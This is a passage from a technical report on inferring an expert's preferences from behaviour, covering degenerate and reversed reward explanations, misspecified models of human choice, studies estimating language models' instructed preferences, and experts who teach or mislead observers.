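Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy. They also show that any sensible pair has a reversed counterpart that fits the same policy. The table applies these pairs to the doctor.

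| Pair | What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Her patients' health | Reasonably well, with some human biases |
| Degenerate: indifferent | Nothing | Follows a fixed list of actions whatever she wants |
| Degenerate: greedy | To do exactly what she does | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Degenerate: anti-greedy | Not to do what she does | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
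| Reversed | Her patients' ill health | Pursues the opposite of what she wants, with the same skill and biases as the sensible doctor |

The greedy pair resembles the reward that shaping produced earlier, which described a doctor who enjoys doing whatever she usually does. The reversed pair is more worrying because a health service acting on it would try to make patients ill for the doctor's sake.

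Softmax gives a simple example of the reversal. If a doctor prescribes the old drug 88 per cent of the time, the log ratio of her choice probabilities is about 2. A β of 1 and a reward gap of 2 units in favour of the old drug would explain this, but so would a β of −1 and a gap of 2 units in favour of the new one. The same is true of the soft Bellman equation, where changing the sign of β and of every reward leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. The earlier calculations assumed that β is positive. Almost everyone would accept that assumption, but it can't be inferred from the doctor's prescriptions.

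An observer acting on the doctor's behalf may be unable to find a cautious policy that does tolerably well whatever she wants. Suppose the health service must choose between treating and waiting, and knows only that the doctor values each between −1 and 1. If it treats with probability q and she values treating at 1 and waiting at −1, it falls short of the best policy by 2 × (1 − q). If her values are reversed, it falls short by 2 × q. Whatever q is, at least one of these shortfalls is 1 or more, which is half the largest possible shortfall.

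Tom Everitt and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2017, for a learner whose reward signal may be corrupt. For any policy the learner follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the greatest regret possible for any policy under any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to an observer who knows nothing about the planner. But the bound describes the worst case, and an observer who already thinks it very unlikely that doctors want their patients to be ill can expect much less regret.

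### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists usually do, doesn't exclude explanations that sound needlessly complicated. Examples are a planner that ignores its input and a doctor who wants the opposite of everything she works for.

They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of it, which computer scientists call its Kolmogorov complexity. A program for any pair that fits can be turned into a program for the policy by adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair. A program for the policy can in turn be made into a program for a degenerate pair with a few more instructions, such as "give a reward of 1 for whatever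 the policy does and 0 for anything else". So

length of degenerate pair ≤ length of any pair that fits + a small constant

Even if the shortest description of the doctor's behaviour mentions her concern for patients, the indifferent planner can contain that whole description and still ignore the reward function it receives. Reversing a sensible pair of planner and reward function is even easier, because it takes only two minus signs.

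Armstrong and Mindermann prove outright that any reward function fits any policy. Their results about simplicity assume a programming language in which a few basic operations, such as putting a minus sign in front of a planner, take only short programs. They argue that any reasonable language meets this condition, but they don't define "reasonable" exactly and call these results semi-formal.

The claim that the sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones is a conjecture. One argument for it is that human biases take a lot of detail to describe. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete planner would have to specify such details. Another argument is that people disagree about what counts as irrational, both across cultures and within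 them, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. Choosing a sensible pair would then require information about whose judgement to follow, and the policy doesn't contain that information.

This second argument is weaker than the first. Disagreement about whether a doctor is irrational may show only that people are bad at judging, and there could still be a simple fact about how she plans. Even if the conjecture is false, though, the sensible pair is only about as simple as its degenerate rivals, so the observer can't identify it by its simplicity. The result for the reversed pair doesn't depend on the conjecture.

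A more promising objection is that simplicity depends on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is the single symbol "0" and every other pair takes a very long program. Small differences in length matter even in ordinary languages, because the usual simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit in its program. A reversed pair ten bits longer than the sensible one would start with odds of about 1,000 to 1 against it. But in a language where "minimise" was a built-in command and "maximise" had to be defined, the odds might favour the reversed pair. Choosing the language to get the right answer would assume the answer that the inference was supposed to find.

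Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length leaves the indifferent pair among the simplest. Limiting only the planner's complexity would favour the greedy pair, whose planner is trivial, and limiting only the reward function's complexity would favour the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero everywhere. Requiring the two parts to be equally complex would exclude both pairs, but a combination that used one pair in half of the situations and the other in the rest could still meet the requirement.

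### Looking inside the expert

The argument so far concerns behaviour, but the observer may have other evidence. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker with Bob. She has a very strong hand, which he can beat only if he holds two particular tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice can call, so that they compare hands, or fold and give him the money already staked.

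Alice calls. Two aims, opposite in this hand, could explain her call. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably can't beat her. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win a large sum, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens.

If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read her code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's manner and call if it was below a half. The code would show which version she was, provided that the variable labelled "chance of winning" did represent her chance of winning. Brains have no such labels, so a neuroscientist would need assumptions to work out what each pattern of activity represented.

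Most people would watch what Alice did when she knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work in practice, but only because we already assume a great deal about how people plan. Asking her has the same limitation, because her answer is another action, and someone who pursued the opposite of her aims would misreport them too. So a doctor's conversations can reveal what her prescriptions don't, as suggested earlier, only if we assume that she mostly says what she thinks.

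### The principle of charity

Philosophers had met this problem in the 1970s, when Donald Davidson and David Lewis each asked how an interpreter could make sense of a stranger from scratch. Davidson was mainly concerned with a stranger who speaks an unknown language. The interpreter needs to know what the stranger believes to work out what the stranger's words mean, and needs to know what the words mean to work out the beliefs. Davidson's solution was a *principle of charity*, under which the interpreter assumes that most of the stranger's beliefs are consistent and true.

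Lewis separated two requirements. Under his version of charity, we attribute the beliefs and desires that a person ought to have, given the life they have led. Under his *rationalisation principle*, we attribute beliefs and desires that give the person good reasons for what they do.

The rationalisation principle excludes the indifferent doctor, who has no reason to do anything, and the two doctors who work against their own aims, but not the greedy doctor, because wanting to do exactly what she does is a good reason for doing it. To exclude her, the observer needs charity about desires. Medical training wouldn't give someone a basic desire to match one particular list of prescriptions.

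Davidson argued that charity is necessary, because if we couldn't interpret a creature as mostly consistent and right, we would have no grounds for saying that it had beliefs. On that view, the degenerate pairs don't describe a mind, so they can't be rival accounts of the doctor's. This answers the sceptic, but it doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann. They claim only that the observer needs *normative assumptions* about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these can't come from observation alone. Charity makes some of these assumptions explicit. Armstrong and Mindermann think people must share such assumptions, because people's judgements of each other's aims and mistakes often agree.

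Lewis's principles leave many ordinary cases undecided. Suppose the doctor keeps prescribing the old drug after strong evidence that the new one is better. The rationalisation principle suggests that she has some reason for this, such as a dislike of novelty. Charity about desires suggests that she wants the best for her patients, as doctors should, and has made a mistake. Lewis doesn't say how much weight each principle should have. The choice between these explanations matters to the health service because it could help her correct a mistake.

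### Calibrating the planner

An observer could learn about the doctor's mistakes from tasks in which her aim is already known. Suppose she does a training exercise with imaginary patients and a published scoring system, and her choices show that she treats a 1 per cent risk as if it were 5 per cent. In her practice, she is indifferent between prescribing and withholding a drug that has a benefit of 1 unit and a 1 per cent risk of a serious harm. An observer who assumed she judged the risk accurately would conclude that she considers the harm 100 times as bad as the benefit is good, but correcting for her bias reduces that figure to 20.

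The correction assumes that she wanted a high score in the exercise, which is a mild normative assumption. It also assumes that she makes the same mistakes with real patients.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this idea on simulated agents. To show why it is needed, they describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work, as people often do. An observer who wrongly blamed a weakness for short-term rewards might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night. A computer assistant that believed this might delete her draft so that she could write it again.

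Their agents moved around grids that contained good and bad squares. Some gave in to temptation on the way to a better reward, some planned only a few steps ahead, and others were over- or underconfident about where their next step would take them. The researchers used a neural network as the planner, which predicted what the agent would do given a grid and a reward function. In one version of the method, they trained the network on grids where they knew the reward function. They then held the network fixed and adjusted the unknown reward functions on other grids until its predictions matched the agent's behaviour.

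In the other version, the researchers knew none of the reward functions and learned them along with the planner. Unrestricted, this method could have modelled the agent as perfectly minimising the reverse of its true reward. To avoid this, they assumed the agent was reasonably good at its task and pushed the network towards optimal planning.

Learning the planner gave better results than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network was less accurate than an exact planning algorithm, and this hurt the results far more than learning the bias helped, even when some reward functions were known. Shah and colleagues concluded that for the foreseeable future it would be better to combine data with what psychologists know about human biases. Better networks could reduce the inaccuracy, but the assumption that an agent plans in the same way on different tasks is harder to justify. Shah and colleagues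 accept that people probably have different biases for different tasks.

### Listing the possible errors

The observer can list a few kinds of mistake that people are known to make and put a prior on each, instead of learning an arbitrary planner. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, allowed for false beliefs and for *time inconsistency*, which is making plans and later abandoning them. They modeled time inconsistency with *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k controls how impatient the agent is.

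Suppose that someone with a k of 1 sets out for lunch. A vegetarian café is six steps away, and she will pass a doughnut shop after four steps. She values a meal at the café at 10 units and a doughnut at 6. At the start, the café is worth 10/7 (about 1.4) and the doughnut 6/5 (1.2), so she heads for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 6 and the café, now two steps away, is worth 10/3 (about 3.3), so she goes in and eats a doughnut. This change of mind could not happen with the ordinary discount factor γ, because walking four steps would raise the value of both meals in the same proportion.

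Evans and colleagues call an agent like this *naive*, because she doesn't foresee giving in. A *sophisticated* agent knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route to avoid the shop. An observer who assumed softmax would probably think the naive agent preferred doughnuts and had taken a strange route to get one. In this example, if the naive agent always takes the option that seems best at the time, the café must be worth more than 1.4 times as much to her as the doughnut, or she wouldn't have set out for it. It must also be worth less than 3 times as much, or she wouldn't have given in.

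The model puts a joint prior on the agent's utilities, beliefs, impatience, random error and type (naive, sophisticated or non-discounting), and uses Bayes' rule to infer them together. In one test, the agent ate twice at a doughnut shop and once at a vegetarian café, which it reached by a detour that avoided the shop. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A model without time inconsistency implied that the agent preferred doughnuts and could explain the detour only as a random error.

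The researchers showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54 per cent of them thought the agent preferred the café. The model's 0.59 is similar, but it is a degree of confidence rather than a share of people. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split. It is still evidence that people don't just count choices, because if they did, most would have said doughnuts.

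The explanations people gave are better evidence. In another experiment, 120 people learned that an agent had gone to the café twice before and knew which restaurants were open. They then rated several explanations of a new trip. When the agent stopped for a doughnut, the highest-rated explanation was that it gave in to temptation. When it took the detour, the highest-rated explanation was that it was avoiding temptation.

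Another 71 people, who knew nothing about the agent's past or beliefs, mentioned false beliefs, such as not knowing about a closer doughnut shop, or simple preferences more often than temptation. The model gave the same three explanations the highest probabilities and also ranked temptation third. Temptation fits the path only if the utilities are in a narrow range, such as 1.4 to 3 in the example above. The model averages over all the utilities the agent might have, so an explanation that needs a narrow range gets a lower probability. Evans and colleagues used people's judgements as the standard because they thought people were good at such inferences in familiar settings, though they wanted later work to find a better standard.

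Sometimes the observer mainly wants to know how skilled the expert is. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) defines expertise as the ability to choose the actions that best serve one's own aims, and measures it by the parameter this report calls the precision β. By this definition, a doctor who aims to make money is highly expert if she reliably prescribes whatever earns her the most.

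The researchers simulated people who steered a robot across a map with preferred roads, slow zones and areas to avoid. These people differed in how much they cared about each kind of zone and in how reliably they steered (β). The observer updated a joint posterior over the preferences and β after each of 20 trips. Across 300 simulations, the joint method worked better than assuming the wrong preferences and inferring only β, or assuming the wrong β and inferring only the preferences. The researchers deliberately chose wrong values for these assumptions, often badly wrong ones, which favors the joint method in the comparison. As they expected, the joint method did worse when the true values were missing from its list of hypotheses.

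The observer had the most trouble with the least skilled people, because after 20 trips it couldn't tell a β of 0.2 from a β of 0.1. If one action is better than another by 1 unit, a person with a β of 0.2 picks it 55 per cent of the time and a person with a β of 0.1 picks it 52 per cent of the time, so the observer needs many choices to tell them apart. Its estimates improved when the researchers doubled the number of trips. The model allowed only a positive β and fixed in advance which features were good and which were bad, so the observer never had to consider a reversed pair.

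### When errors make aims easier to see

An expert's errors can help an observer infer her aims if the observer knows what kind of errors she makes. Suppose a doctor prefers an old drug to a new one. If she never errs, she prescribes the old drug every time, whether she values it 1 unit more or 3. If she instead chooses by softmax with a β of 1, she prescribes it 73 per cent of the time in the first case and 95 per cent in the second, so the observer can infer how strongly she prefers it from how often she errs.

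Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that systematic errors can also help reveal an expert's preferences. In their example, a driver who plans far ahead merges into a lane in the same way whether she likes to go fast or slowly. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if she likes speed and stays in the lane if she doesn't, so only the short-sighted driver's actions reveal her preference.

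The researchers simulated eight kinds of irrationality by changing parts of the Bellman equation. For example, an optimistic agent exaggerated the probability of good outcomes, and a short-sighted one gave too little weight to later rewards. They created 20 random decision problems, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. An observer who knew the agent's exact bias calculated the posterior over reward functions from up to 30 of the agent's actions.

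Seven of the eight kinds of irrationality, at some strength, led to better inferences than perfect rationality, the exception being a bias in how agents perceive gains and losses. Optimism of a certain strength was the most informative. But many other strengths made inference worse, especially extreme ones, and the comparison used each bias at its best strength, which favoured the biases. Chan and colleagues also proved that in some problems a rational agent's behaviour reveals nothing about its reward, while a certain irrational agent's behaviour reveals as much as any behaviour could.

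A real observer doesn't know the doctor's exact bias, and mistaking it can lead to seriously wrong inferences. Still, the result shows that the preferences of a less rational expert whose habits the observer understands may be easier to infer than those of the most rational expert available.

### Estimating preferences and errors in language models

Language models are convenient experts for this purpose because researchers can tell them what to value and watch them make thousands of choices. In an October 2026 study, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model played three games with a scripted partner whose rule it knew. In the first, players could give up some of their own payoff to benefit each other. In the second, they risked a loss if their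 combined contributions were too small. In the third, they could exhaust a shared resource. The games lasted one to five rounds, and every choice also affected an environmental score.

The researchers assumed that a model values an outcome, apart from a fixed scaling, at

m × [(1 − a) × own money + a × partner's money] − q × (gap between them) + e × environmental score

Here m, q and e are the weights on money, equality and the environment, and a is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner. A negative q represents a preference for inequality. The absolute values of m, q and e must add up to 1, because otherwise their scale could not be separated from β.

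The planner has five parameters. Besides β and the discount factor γ, they are a tendency to repeat the last action, the probability ω of looking only one step ahead, and the probability ε of choosing at random. The probability of an action is

P(action) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P(action | plans to the end) + ω × P(action | looks one step ahead)] + ε / (number of actions)

The two probabilities inside the brackets come from softmax with the added tendency to repeat. The priors favour good planning, so the method infers errors only when the choices support them. The researchers sampled from the joint posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo and marginalised over the errors to get a posterior over preferences. A model that contributes little may give little weight to its partner or plan poorly, and the joint posterior allows for both explanations.

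The researchers wrote 24 sets of instructions, or personas, that told the models what to care about, and also tested the models without any. They gave each model 500 scenarios per game under each condition, and repeated 100 of them ten times to measure its consistency. The models also took 15 tests of one-off choices, mostly adapted from research on people's preferences. The table compares some instructed weights with the average estimates.

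| Instructed weight | Estimate from games | Estimate from tests |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's share of money weight: 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Partner's share of money weight: 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Money: 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Money: 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Equality: −0.5 | −0.27 | −0.34 |

The estimates followed the instructions closely overall, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in the three games and 0.83 in the tests. They separated extreme values better than intermediate ones. In the games, personas with money weights of 1/3 and 1/2 had almost the same average estimates, 0.47 and 0.48.

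The researchers also tested whether they needed to fit both preferences and errors, by predicting choices in scenarios they had left out of the fitting. Predictions were worse when they fixed the preferences at the instructed values, even if they still fitted the errors, and when they fitted the preferences but assumed nearly perfect planning. Parameters fitted to one game generally predicted choices in another at least as accurately as assuming that the model followed its instructions perfectly. This is good evidence that the estimates describe something stable, though a different split between preferences and errors might predict just as well.

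Without instructions, the models seemed to have different preferences in different settings. In the tests, all three valued their partner's money about as much as their own and gave the environment a high weight. In the games, they gave almost no weight to their partner's money. Poor planning can't be the whole explanation, because even in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, the models earned more for themselves than the tests predicted.

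Abels and colleagues acknowledge that estimating preferences and errors together doesn't prove there is only one way to separate them. For example, the persona told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.88 and 0.99 in two of the games but only 0.42 in the game with the shared resource. The models may have followed the instruction less faithfully there, or the game may have distinguished the weights poorly, since taking less of the resource can also earn a player more money. Or the models may have made a kind of mistake that was not among the five parameters, which the method would have recorded as weaker concern for the environment.

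## What happens when the observer's model is wrong

If a language model makes a kind of mistake that Abels and colleagues' five parameters don't cover, every combination of preferences and errors they considered is false. Bayes' rule still produces a posterior, because it divides all the probability among the hypotheses the observer supplies.

A model is *misspecified* if it doesn't contain the process that produced the actions. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) think every model of human choice is misspecified, except perhaps in very narrow settings. A complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science, but most models in use amount to optimal choice with some noise. The observer therefore needs to know whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct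 answers.

### The closest wrong hypothesis

Suppose the doctor prescribes the old drug to 70 per cent of her patients, and the observer considers only two explanations. If she dislikes the new drug, she should prescribe the old one 88 per cent of the time, and if she favours the new drug, 12 per cent of the time. Both explanations are wrong. Which one the observer ends up believing depends on their *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the truth. For a hypothesis H, this is

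D(H) = Σ P_true(a) × log(P_true(a) / P(a | H))

The sum runs over the possible actions. D(H) is zero if H gives every action its true probability, and positive otherwise. It is how much lower the log-likelihood per action is, on average, under H than under the true probabilities. Here it is 0.12 for dislike and 0.92 for favouring the new drug, so each prescription raises the log odds of dislike by 0.8 on average. After fifty prescriptions, 35 of them for the old drug, the evidence favours dislike by e⁴⁰ to 1. The observer is practically certain of a hypothesis under which she would prescribe the old drug 88 per cent of the time, although she actually prescribed it 70 per cent of the time.

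*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses even when none is true. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) showed that for very flexible models, the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses that diverge least from the truth, among those the prior allows. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) showed that for models with a fixed number of parameters, the posterior approaches a normal distribution that narrows around the hypothesis closest to the truth. The main conditions are that the likelihood varies smoothly, that a single hypothesis is closest, and that the prior gives some probability to its neighbourhood. A correct model also produces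 a narrow normal posterior, so a narrow posterior doesn't show that the model is right.

If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle. This happens when a doctor prescribes each drug half the time and the observer's two hypotheses are equally far from that rate. Each old-drug prescription adds 2 to the log odds of dislike, and each new-drug prescription subtracts 2. If the observer starts with even odds and sees 55 old-drug and 45 new-drug prescriptions, the odds of dislike are almost 500 million to 1. A later run of new-drug prescriptions could make the observer just as certain of the opposite.

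The posterior can also understate or overstate the uncertainty about which hypothesis is closest to the truth. In an example from Kleijn and van der Vaart, the observer estimates a mean from measurements he believes have a standard deviation of 1. If their standard deviation is really 3, his 95 per cent interval contains the true mean only 49 per cent of the time. Treating linked choices as independent, such as prescriptions written during the same drug shortage, also makes the interval too narrow. If nine prescriptions all follow from one decision, an interval that counts them separately is a third as wide as it should be.

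### Leaving out the true explanation

Suppose the doctor has never heard of the new drug, and the observer leaves this explanation off the list. Perhaps the hospital required every doctor to attend a talk about the drug, and the observer doesn't know that she missed it. The observer rescales the other priors to add up to one, which gives 0.5 that she favours the new drug, 0.375 that she dislikes it and 0.125 that she has a rule against it. The doctor keeps prescribing the old drug.

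| Old-drug prescriptions | P(dislike), unawareness left out | P(rule), unawareness left out | P(rule), unawareness included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.33 |

The observer becomes sure of a principle that the doctor doesn't hold. If the list had included unawareness, the probability of a rule could never have risen above a third. The mistake resembles the choice-set errors described earlier, since the observer wrongly assumes that the doctor considered the new drug.

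The rule's divergence from the truth is zero here, because a doctor who follows the rule and an unaware doctor both prescribe the old drug every time. The observer therefore forecasts accurately, and after fifty prescriptions he gives the old drug a probability of more than 99.9 per cent for the next patient. But he will advise the health service not to send the doctor a leaflet, which would have had an even chance of persuading her.

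If a colleague told her about the drug and she prescribed it, updating would not reveal the mistake in the observer's model. As in the earlier calculation, nearly all the probability would shift to dislike, and the observer would conclude that she had known about the drug all along. The sign of the mistake is the small denominator in Bayes' rule, only about 0.0006 here. Normalising discards this number, so the observer has to check it separately.

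An observer could reserve some probability for "none of the above", but he can't use Bayes' rule to update that probability until he decides how likely each action would be if that hypothesis were true.

### Which errors in the choice rule are harmless

The observer's list may include the right preferences but link them to actions by the wrong rule. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an observer with unlimited data, who knows the expert's policy exactly. The observer assumes that a rule f turns reward functions into policies, but the expert follows a different rule, g. The observer therefore finds a reward R₁ that explains the policy under f, while the expert's real reward is R₂:

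f(R₁) = g(R₂)

The assumed rule is *robust* to the true one if R₁ and R₂ are equivalent whenever this equation holds. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires the same policies to be optimal under both rewards, and the stricter one requires both rewards to rank all policies in the same order.

By the weaker standard, softmax is robust to many errors. The observer will correctly infer which policies are best for the expert as long as she takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. The inference is still correct if she picks the third-best drug more often than the second-best, although softmax rules that out. This guarantee applies to Ramachandran and Amir's version of softmax, in which the expert calculates values as though she will make no errors in future. It doesn't apply to the soft Bellman equation, under which her most frequent action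 may not be the optimal one.

By the stricter standard, the only harmless error in either version is a wrong precision β, which changes only the scale of the inferred reward. This is useful because β is often hard to estimate. If the observer assumes that the expert never errs, no departure from that assumption is harmless by either standard.

### How a small error becomes a large one

Neither version is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong transition model. Even a slightly wrong discount factor can lead to a reward that is more than slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate supposed otherwise in 2023, but showed this in their next paper.

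Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how far apart two rewards are. They remove the parts of each reward that can't affect the ranking of policies, such as shaping terms, rescale what is left to a length of 1, and halve the distance between the results. The final distance is 0 if both rewards rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. An assumed rule is ε-robust if this distance between the inferred and true rewards never exceeds ε. The ordinary distance between the original rewards would be misleading, because doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot without changing the preferences, and a tiny reward is close to its negative even though they represent opposite preferences.

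They prove that if the discount factor is wrong by any amount at all, however small, softmax is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. The earlier example of the doctor who cares about health, and whose patient is well at the next visit only if she treats, shows how this can happen. Her discount factor is 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.89. One reward that fits her behaviour under this assumption gives her 179.8 units for treating and takes away 200 at every visit where the patient is well:

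179.8 − 0.89 × 200 = 1.8

Treating is then worth 1.8 units more than waiting, as her choices imply. But with the correct discount factor,

179.8 − 0.9 × 200 = −0.2

A health service that adopted this reward on her behalf and planned with the right discount factor would stop treating patients, because the inferred reward ranks policies in the opposite order to hers. The same reversal can occur however small the error in the discount factor, though smaller errors require larger numbers.

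A wrong transition model causes similar trouble. If an action can have several outcomes, only its average reward affects behaviour. Large gains and losses may cancel out under the probabilities the observer assumes but not under the true ones.

Small errors in the policy itself can also matter. A doctor with a β of 1 who values treating 0.01 units more than waiting treats 50.25 per cent of the time, and one who values it 0.01 units less treats 49.75 per cent of the time. An error of half a percentage point in the policy can therefore lead the observer to infer the opposite preference. Skalse and Abate prove that fixing the overall size of the reward doesn't remove the problem, because shaping terms can account for nearly all of that size.

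These worst cases show that the observer has no guarantee of being right, but they don't show that he will usually be wrong. The reward in the example would be strange for a doctor to want, and a prior that favours small rewards would give it almost no probability. If the observer assumes that the reward depends only on the patient's condition, the same error in the discount factor changes the inferred value of health from 2 to 2.02. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but the restriction must not exclude the true reward.

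### When better models give better answers

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) starts with its own worst case. Suppose a doctor can choose any dose, and the observer sees her give 5.13 mg. Doctors with one unusual preference might strongly favor doses very close to 5.13 mg. If the range of such doses is narrow enough, this habit barely changes their overall choice probabilities, but it makes the observed dose far more probable under that preference. An observer who doesn't know about the habit may infer a very different preference, even though his model is nearly right about every kind of doctor.

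This requires a habit that happens to match the data, so Hong and colleagues look for a condition that excludes such cases. They assume that the log-probability of each action, plotted against the parameters of the reward, always curves downwards by at least some amount c. They call this *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further can't make vanilla popular again. Under this condition,

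expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the assumed and true choice probabilities, averaged over the situations the expert meets. Halving this divergence halves the limit on the error.

They also give a limit on how much divergence a wrong discount factor can cause. For the doctor with two actions, rewards of up to 2 units and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the limit is 7.3, but the actual divergence is about 0.00002. The result shows that the divergence shrinks as the model improves, but the limit is too loose for an observer to estimate the divergence in a particular case.

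Skalse and Abate object that strong log-concavity is hard to interpret and that Hong and colleagues don't establish when to expect it. They also object to the use of the ordinary distance between rewards and to the assumption that only one reward fits the data best. These assumptions largely explain why the two papers' results seem to conflict. Strong log-concavity requires the log-probability to curve downwards in every direction, but adding a shaping term to a reward leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the log-probability is flat in that direction. Strong log-concavity therefore excludes the ambiguity that allowed the doctor's inferred reward to contain 179.8 and −200. An observer can rely on the optimistic result only after something else, such as a justified restriction on the reward, has removed that ambiguity.

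The experiments also avoid this ambiguity. In three grid worlds, the only unknown was the reward for reaching a goal. The simulated experts either underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction or cared too little about later rewards. In a computer game about landing a spacecraft, the only unknown was the position of the landing pad. In both settings, the inferred reward was more accurate when the model of the expert was more accurate.

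Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing the landing game and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the observer's model from near-perfect play towards this human-like play, the error in the inferred position fell. This is encouraging, but they tested only one series of models, which led to the correct one. Adding one realistic bias to a model while leaving out another may not reduce the error in the same way.

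### An expert who acts for an audience

An expert may behave differently if she knows that someone is learning from her. On a ward round, a senior doctor may order a test she would normally skip, to teach the trainees what to look for. An observer who takes this for her usual practice will overestimate how much she values the test.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a person showing a robot a route. The robot knows that it may use the pavement but not whether it may cross the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who is simply walking uses the grass or the pavement equally often, but a person who is teaching always uses the grass, to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed and sees the person use the pavement. The probability that grass is allowed falls to 1/3 if the person is simply walking, and to 0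 if the person is teaching.

The robot may be wrong about which of these she is doing. The table gives the average squared difference between the robot's probability and the truth, so lower values are better.

| | Robot assumes she is simply walking | Robot assumes she is teaching |
|---|---|---|
| She is teaching | 0.06 | 0 |
| She is simply walking | 0.17 | 0.25 |

Wrongly assuming that the expert is teaching is worse than wrongly assuming that she isn't, because the robot becomes certain that grass is forbidden when she just happened to take the pavement.

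Milli and Dragan prove that this holds for a class of problems that includes *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016. This approach treats the person and the robot as players in a game who receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. She therefore benefits from actions that reveal it, and the robot benefits from working it out. In one version, she gives demonstrations and the robot then acts alone. The robot's best strategy is to infer a posterior over reward functions and maximize the average reward under that posterior.

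The proof takes three steps. Let H₀ be a person who acts normally and R₀ the robot that responds best to her. H₁ is a teacher who changes her behaviour so that R₀ does at least as well as before, and R₁ is the robot that responds best to the teacher. If U is their shared payoff, then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to the teacher, the second because the teacher's changes help R₀, and the third because R₀ is the best response to normal behaviour. A robot that mistakes a teacher for an ordinary person therefore does at least as well as one that mistakes an ordinary person for a teacher.

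To test this on real people, Milli and Dragan used data from an experiment that Ho and colleagues published in 2016. Sixty people moved around grids towards a goal worth 10 points. The grids had tiles in three colours, and each colour was either safe or deducted 2 points, which made eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only from their own moves. Others knew that another person would watch them and then move around a different grid, and that they would also receive that person's points. These teachers were more likely to visit several safe colours and to walk in loops over safe tiles.

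An observer who assumed teaching did worst with the people who weren't teaching, as the proof predicts. But even with the teachers, the observer who assumed normal behaviour did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that only 70 per cent of the teachers fitted the model of teaching better than the model of normal behaviour. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the accuracy of the observer who assumed teaching fell to 90 per cent, while the other observer's hardly changed. But the observer who assumed teaching was still more accurate in the simulation, so the real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways too.

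When an observer doesn't know whether an expert is teaching, it seems safer to treat her actions as normal behaviour by default. The argument for this depends on her wanting the observer to learn.

### An expert who wants to mislead

In the model of teaching that Milli and Dragan tested, the teacher gets a bonus for each action, equal to κ times the increase in the probability that a trusting observer assigns to her true reward function. If κ is negative, she prefers actions that hide her aims. The proof then fails at its second step, because an expert who adapts to a trusting observer makes that observer's inferences worse.

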